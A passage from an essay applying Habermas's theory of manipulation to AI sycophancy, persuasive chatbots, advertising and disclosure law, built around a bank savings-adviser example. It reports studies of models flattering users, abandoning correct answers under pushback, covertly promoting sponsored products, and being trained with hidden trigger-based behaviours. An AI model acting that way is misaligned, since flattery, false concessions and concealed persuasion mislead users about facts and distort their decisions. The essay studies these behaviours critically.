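| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of these versions, or with a milder sycophantic one, about social media rules, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the version without special instructions. Yet in an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people asked what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

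The two sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary model. This suggests that users dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra flattery, although the ordinary model was already agreeable. The participants also discussed opinions and emails, so they may never have seen the hard-sycophantic version retract a correct factual statement.

The harm in this study was small or hard to detect. Which version people talked to made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. But people who talked to the objective version were more likely to become less confident than those who talked to the ordinary model. Naveed and Fain also summarise two studies with clearer effects. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made people in personal conflicts surer that they were right and less willing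 to repair the relationship. Steve Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic conversations about politics made people more extreme and more certain in their attitudes.

Developers can reduce sycophancy, but they may overcorrect. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise. If a bank trained its AI adviser only against reassuring customers, the adviser might talk them out of accounts that suit them.

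### Who is deceived about what?

Suppose a customer tells the reassuring adviser that she plans to lock away all of her 8,000 euros, and it replies, "That sounds like a very sensible plan." She mistakenly thinks the adviser agrees because her plan is good. It might have praised almost any plan she proposed with confidence, and she has no easy way of finding this out.

She may also be deceiving herself a little. If she is like the participants in Naveed and Fain's study, she would say she wanted the truth but give a lower rating to an adviser that contradicted her. Ratings like hers helped produce the reassurance, so the chat resembles the family dinner, where everyone helps avoid the awkward subject.

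The developer comes closest to the 1981 definition. A company that rewards thumbs-up ratings is pursuing users' approval, but it may sincerely believe it is only making the system more helpful. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released its GPT-4o update because users rated it well, although some of the company's testers had found it slightly "off". A company that wants people to like its product has a motive to believe such ratings, much as the doctors had a motive to think their free trips were harmless.

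But a motive to believe something isn't proof of self-deception, and OpenAI may simply have weighed the evidence badly. People usually correct an ordinary mistake once somebody points it out, whereas a self-deceived person finds reasons not to. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it, so its error looks more like an ordinary mistake. If a company kept rewarding its model for thumbs-up ratings for years and answered every complaint by citing how satisfied its users were, self-deception would be the better explanation. If it admitted internally that the ratings favoured flattery but carried on because flattery kept people subscribing, it would be manipulating its users.

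The model itself would be self-deceived only if it had something like a belief that it was giving honest advice. OpenAI called the updated model's replies "disingenuous", which usually implies that the speaker knows better. The models that gave up firmly held answers come nearest to self-deception. When one of them generates "You're right, I apologise," it seems to restate a disagreement as an agreement, as the mother did with the prospectus. However, Yao and colleagues measured the firmness of an answer only before the user objected, so the objection may have changed the model's view completely, even though it gave no good reason to.

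Researchers could check whether an AI adviser still disagrees with a customer after conceding a point. Suppose the adviser correctly states that early withdrawal costs 160 euros, the customer insists that it costs 80, and the adviser apologizes and accepts her figure. The customer then asks how much she would get back if she withdrew early. If the adviser calculates with 160 euros, the agreement was superficial. If it uses 80, its answer is consistent with its concession, and there is less reason to speak of a pseudo-consensus.

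### Can a model describe its own habits?

A speaker who can describe what she is doing is not unaware of it in the way the mother is. Some experiments suggest that models can describe habits they learned in training, even if nobody has described those habits to them.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as preferring risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without naming the behaviour in the examples. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models trained on risky choices described themselves as inclined to take risks, and one trained on insecure code generated the sentence "The code I write is insecure." Betley and colleagues also trained models to behave differently whenever a certain trigger appeared. These models could sometimes correctly report that they had such a hidden behaviour, but by default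 they couldn't name the trigger.

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between things such as flats and loans according to randomly generated preferences, such as giving one feature a lot of weight and another little. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately, and additional training improved their reports. Because the preferences were random, the models could not have copied the right answers from anything people had written about AI.

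That precaution matters for sycophancy because people often complain online that chatbots flatter them. If a customer asks the savings adviser whether it tends to agree too easily, a truthful "yes" may only repeat what people say about chatbots in general. For a better test, researchers would train one copy of a model to give in to objections and another to hold firm, without describing either habit in the training examples. They would then ask both copies how often they would abandon a correct answer and compare the replies with how the copies behave. If each copy described itself correctly, it would be hard to call the habit unconscious.

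Even a model that knows it tends to be sycophantic might not notice when it is doing it, just as a man can admit that he interrupts people and still not notice that he has just done so. Knowing about the habit would therefore not turn every sycophantic reply into manipulation. The case would be different if the model could identify a reply as flattery at the time and generated it anyway.

### A habit with nothing to hide

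The pseudo-consensus lets the family see itself as one that always agrees, which it could no longer do if the mother admitted that her son doesn't want the bakery. Habermas quotes the Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing's impression that people defend their sense of identity more intensely the more it rests on fantasy. This is why the mother doesn't notice the conflict, and why pointing it out once would probably not help.

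A sycophantic model does not obviously deceive itself. Training made it more likely to agree, which doesn't require it to hide anything from itself. It also doesn't show the resistance that psychoanalysts expect. If a user tells a sycophantic chatbot that it was only flattering her, it will probably apologize immediately, but this proves little because apologizing is another way of agreeing with her.

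Conflicting rewards in training aren't enough to show that a model is deceiving itself. Developers reward models both for being accurate and for pleasing users, and these rewards sometimes conflict, but a thermostat that balances comfort against the heating bill also has conflicting demands and isn't deceiving itself. There would also have to be some sign that the model avoids finding out about the conflict. Dana and Loewenstein's research suggests a way to test for this. Researchers could give a model a search tool and a user with a strong opinion, and check whether the model stops opening sources that might contradict the user. They would have to compare this with its searches for a user who expresses no opinion. A model that searched selectively and then presented its findings as balanced would resemble the doctors more closely than one that merely says "You're right".

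Until someone finds behaviour like this, the 1981 definition doesn't fit sycophantic models well. The broader 1974 idea fits better, because a model can violate sincerity or rightness in a conversation that seems to go smoothly. Even so, "unaware" would mean only that nothing in the model registers the violation, which is also true of a parrot repeating a phrase it doesn't understand.

The bank does have a reason to deceive itself, because it wants to see itself as an honest adviser but earns more when customers keep their money in its accounts. Suppose a clerk reports that customers keep calling in tears about the withdrawal penalty, and her managers reply that the adviser has never had better ratings. They may believe that the ratings settle the matter.

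## Does declaring the persuasive aim remove the manipulation?

A bank could try to stop deceiving its customers, or itself, by telling customers what it had rewarded, as in version C. Manipulation in Habermas's sense requires concealment, so the notice should leave only open strategic action. But the notice may not reveal everything that matters to a customer, and "open strategic action" may not be the right term for what remains.

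### When a request becomes a threat

Habermas's examples of open strategic action are much harsher than a savings chat. In the 1988 essay, he returns to S and H to show what changes once nothing is hidden. In this version, H is law-abiding and has found out about the burglary, so S can no longer get the money just by asking. He adds that if she refuses, he will tell the police how deeply she is already involved (p. 225).

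H's possible answers change too. She could have refused the request by saying that S had no right to ask this of her, but she refuses the threat by saying that he has nothing he can use against her (p. 226). She is now disputing his power instead of his justification, which Habermas describes as power claims replacing validity claims. Habermas thinks a good reason could convince anyone, whereas a threat only gives a particular person a motive in particular circumstances.

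Karl-Otto Apel, who developed discourse ethics with Habermas, thought that Habermas had neglected openly strategic action. Filipiak (2017) explains the objection in *Strategic actions according to Jürgen Habermas*. Habermas says that strategic talk depends on communicative talk because a strategic speaker has to look as if he were offering arguments. This is true of a speaker who hides his aim. But a bank robber pretends nothing, so his conduct doesn't even implicitly acknowledge that agreement comes first. Apel also thinks Habermas can't rely on everyday life being mostly communicative, because people coordinate their plans strategically just as often.

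Habermas answers that threats borrow their meaning from sincere uses of the same sentences (p. 226), but this isn't a very good answer. In a threat, a sanction replaces the reasons that would normally support a request, and nobody could learn that part of a threat's meaning from friendly requests.

Apel agreed with Habermas that communicative action is more basic than strategic action, but he wanted to prove it differently. He reasoned that anyone who argues for a view is asking others to accept it because of the reasons given. Someone who argues that force settles everything therefore contradicts himself by arguing. Apel called this an ultimate justification, and Habermas refused to accept it.

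Apel's objection seems stronger than his remedy. A robber who shouts "Hands up!" and leaves with the money hasn't argued for anything, so he hasn't contradicted himself. The remedy works better for version C, though Apel didn't have such a case in mind. After the bank declares its aim, its adviser gives reasons that the bank hopes customers will find convincing. It would be inconsistent for the bank to invite customers to weigh those reasons and then, when one turns out to be false, reply that it had warned them in the notice.

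### Selling a bicycle honestly

Suppose a student is selling her bicycle to pay the rent. She asks for 200 euros and mentions that she replaced the chain in spring. The buyer has to believe that she means the offer and that the chain is new, but he doesn't have to share her wish for money or think that she deserves it.

This fits Habermas's category of weak communicative action (pp. 326–327), in which people owe each other honesty but don't appeal to shared norms. The student and the buyer pursue their own interests and need to agree only on the facts and on whether each is serious. Two flatmates discussing who ought to clean the kitchen would need strong communicative action, because they also have to justify their goals to each other.

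According to Filipiak, James Johnson complained in 1991 that Habermas's wish to put communicative action first led him to view strategic action too negatively. The weak category partly answers this complaint, because people pursuing their own advantage can now act communicatively. Habermas even lets them seek effects beyond agreement, provided that their illocutionary aims dominate (p. 329). For a salesman, "dominate" could mean that he would rather lose the sale than get it by misleading the customer.

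An honest sales agent or advocate, human or artificial, could then belong in this category and would not be a strategic actor. Suppose a lifeboat charity's chatbot begins by saying it is there to ask for donations. It can leave out the case for giving to a hospice instead, because nobody expects a fundraiser to make it. But if a donor asks how much of the money goes on salaries, the answer has to be true. Habermas introduced the category for simple announcements and demands, so applying it to a whole sales conversation stretches it, but the same two claims are at stake.

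Strategic speakers also exchange information, but each treats the other's words as clues. Habermas mentions the Cuban missile crisis, in which a shot across the bows of Russian ships had to convey what a verbal announcement could not (p. 333). A customer who has read version C's notice may likewise see "3 per cent" in the chat, wonder why the adviser brought it up, and look for something more reliable than what the adviser says.

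Whether she needs to be so suspicious depends on what the adviser does after the notice. Rewarding sign-ups can make invented deadlines more common, and a customer who knows the bank wants her to sign still doesn't know that the deadline is invented. If the adviser deceives her about a particular fact like this, it is still concealed strategic action, even though the bank has declared its general aim.

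The name "savings adviser" causes another problem. Habermas lists advice among the speech acts that need the backing of a norm (p. 328), and people expect an adviser, unlike a seller, to put their interests first. If version C still calls the assistant "your savings adviser" underneath the notice, the bank is giving customers two incompatible descriptions of it, and some will believe the name. "Sales assistant" would fit the notice better.

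### Four things a bank could disclose

A deployer can declare that the speaker is an AI, or whose interest it serves, or what it is meant to achieve, or how its words are chosen. These declarations convey very different things, though people often call them all "transparency". Suppose the bank replaced version C's notice with only one of the following lines.

| What the bank discloses | Possible wording | What the customer still would not know |
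|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | "You are chatting with an AI." | Whether the bank gains from her decision, and how |
| Whose interest it serves | "This assistant works for the bank." | Whether the bank wants well-advised customers, as in version A, or just sign-ups |
| What it is meant to achieve | "This assistant is here to get you to open an account." | Whether it plays down the withdrawal penalty to do so |
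| How its words are chosen | "We trained it to give the answers that win the most sign-ups." | Which facts are missing from her own chat, and whether the account suits her |

The actual notice covers the first three points and part of the fourth. Customers learn that the bank trained the adviser to get sign-ups, but not what habits it picked up. The bank may not know either until it has tested the adviser. If testing showed that the adviser leaves out the withdrawal penalty in most chats where it matters, telling customers so would help them far more than restating the bank's aims.

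The avowability test implies that how much the bank must disclose depends on what would change the customer's answer. One customer may refuse to take financial advice from any machine, so the first line is enough to change her answer. Another may assume that every bank wants to sell her something and have no objection until she hears about the penalty.

### Labels that change nothing and warnings that do

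Researchers have tested the first kind of disclosure most often. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

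Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a declaration of purpose in a live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a model called gpt-5.6-terra about one of 60 policies. The researchers used the most effective prompt from the large study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tells the model to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it is doing so. The chatbot worked in the same way for everyone. Only what people read around the chat differed:

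- The control group saw no disclosure.
- A second group saw an official EU badge and a statement that they were about to talk to an AI, with a banner repeating this during the chat.
- A third group saw the same badge and also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The card quoted the instructions, including the one to hide the aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the control group, 13.1 in the group with only the AI label, and 6.3 in the group that knew the aim. The researchers could rule out an effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Declaring the aim reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies.

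The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent said afterwards that they had talked to one, and almost three in ten of the control group, who had seen no label, said they remembered one.

Those who knew the aim also behaved more like people assessing claims. They reported mentally arguing back more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and wrote slightly more messages than the control group. They found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, but were barely angrier. They judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it.

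It is harder to say what put the third group on its guard. The researchers had presented the chat to all three groups as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so everyone could guess whose interest the chatbot served and roughly what it was for. The third group learned the aim explicitly, but also learned that somebody had told the chatbot to hide it, which is a good reason to distrust a speaker whatever the aim is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the parts of the disclosure. A further group could read the aim without the instruction to conceal it, which would be closer to version C. I would expect persuasion to fall less in that group.

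The effect might also wear off as people get used to such notices. Because participants had to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, the study doesn't show how many people would close the chat as soon as they read the card.

### Warned shoppers

Shoppers in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues reacted much less to a warning. In one condition, the researchers told people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored". In that condition, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2 per cent who did so without disclosure.

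This may be partly because participants didn't fully take in the warning. The researchers asked them afterwards whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average was 35 per cent among people who had received the warning and seen the labels, and 18 per cent among those who hadn't.

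The shoppers also had less reason to resist than the people discussing policies. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the others, and someone who wants a good thriller may not care who benefits from her choice. The same warning could matter more if the sponsored product were worse than its rivals, such as a savings account that pays less interest.

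After the task, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. They made this choice again after the researchers explained the experiment and named the sponsored books. The share who kept the book, originally between 30 and 39 per cent, fell by about 5 percentage points in each condition where the chatbot promoted books, so about one in seven of those who had wanted their book no longer did. A hearer's response should survive her learning how the speaker produced it, so this is a more direct test than a warning in advance. But participants could only swap the book for money, so anyone who would now have preferred a different book could not say so.

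The drop was just as large among people who had received the warning. Perhaps being told that "some" books are sponsored is different from learning that one's own choice was sponsored, or perhaps people dislike having been in an experiment about persuasion.

### If persuasion survives the warning

The warned shoppers still chose sponsored books far more often than shoppers whose chatbot only listed those books first, 26.8 per cent of whom chose one. About five-sixths of the increase that active promotion produced over that baseline remained after the warning, so most of the effect didn't depend on hiding the fact that the chatbot was promoting something. For shoppers who understood the warning, Habermas's third condition is not met with regard to that fact.

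This doesn't show that the chatbot convinced them with good reasons. Some may have forgotten the warning by the time they chose. Others may have given in to enthusiasm or pressure that works even when it isn't hidden, as Janice did when she cancelled her trip. The chatbot could also have said something false about a book, which a "Sponsored" label wouldn't reveal. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check the claims in each chat and ask people why they chose as they did.

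A drop in persuasion is also easy to misread. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was half as persuasive when people knew its aim, but this doesn't show that half of its original effect came from manipulation. Some people may have stopped listening, or everyone may have listened less. Some of what they discounted may have been true and relevant, so suspicion can make even a frank campaign less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people, and that being open about it would make the chatbots less effective.

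### Ads beside the answer and ads inside it

The largest business of this kind in late 2026 keeps its ads separate from its chatbot's answers. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the first ads as text only, with a company's name, logo and link in a section marked "sponsored" below the chat. In October OpenAI announced a test of picture ads in the United States, starting with users who generate images. Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads, and OpenAI maintains that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers.

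OpenAI's advertising business has grown fast. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published at the end of August, reported that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of 1 billion dollars a year. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform and ads were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries at 83.

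Suppose a man asks ChatGPT how to move a piano, and an ad for a removal firm appears under the answer. He can see that it is an ad and who placed it, and can guess what the firm wants. He may not know how the ad got there. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model infers what a user wants over several messages, runs an auction and places the winning ad. Some users would find this intrusive, but the ad can work without him mistaking it for ChatGPT's own advice, so it differs from version B in the respect that matters for manipulation.

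All of this depends on the answers staying independent of the ads, which a user can't check from inside a chat. OpenAI also offers advertisers tools that measure the impact of their ads (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). If OpenAI ever rewarded the model for raising that measured impact, the answers would become part of the selling, and the "sponsored" label on the ads below them would make the answers look more impartial than they were.

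Sales agents that recommend products within the conversation have no such separation. Salvi and colleagues cite surveys in which 30 to 45 per cent of American consumers used generative AI to research and compare products, and about 23 per cent bought something with its help in December 2025. A shop's own chatbot is the easier case, because people who open a chat on a bookshop's website expect it to sell them books. They have less reason to expect a general assistant they use to compare shops to be selling them something.

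The book experiment gives some idea of what a hidden sponsor could achieve there. When the researchers told the models to promote sponsored books without people noticing, 40.7 per cent of participants chose one, and only 14.6 per cent reported any bias. The models were less persuasive when they hid the promotion than when they were openly enthusiastic, but a company that feared complaints might still choose to hide it.

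### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation and disclosure in separate articles. Article 5, whose bans have applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

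Habermas's definition does not require harm. If version B gets a customer to open an account that pays slightly less than its rivals, or costs her 160 euros when she withdraws early, the bank has manipulated her but has probably not broken Article 5. The article is broader than Habermas's definition in one way, because it covers systems that have a distorting effect even if that is not their objective.

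Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that Article 50 became applicable on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide chatbots to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Version B complies as soon as the bank says that its adviser is an AI, but this disclosure changed nothing in the experiments.

California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, is also about identity. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about the bot's artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law would not obviously have covered the Zurich researchers' invented survivors even if every reader had been in California, because the researchers weren't selling anything or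 trying to influence an election.

An older European law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, comes closer to Habermas. Under the directive, a trader misleads consumers by failing to identify the commercial intent of a practice, if the context doesn't make that intent apparent and the omission is likely to lead the average consumer to make a transaction she would not otherwise have made. This closely resembles the third condition of manipulation. The bank could reply that everybody knows banks want to sell accounts. A regulator could test that reply by comparing sign-ups with and without version C's notice.

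The directive covers traders but not political campaigns. For those, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to identify an advertisement as political and name its sponsor. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the logic behind the selection. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but the researchers suggest it as a model. They want deployers to declare a chatbot's intent and instructions as well as the fact that it is an AI. These declarations would be binding and open to audit, because a deployer could lie about the chatbot's purpose.

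An auditor could compare a declaration with the written instructions fairly easily. But version B's purpose came from its training, and it might be instructed only to be polite and helpful, so the bank could publish its instructions in full without mentioning sign-ups.
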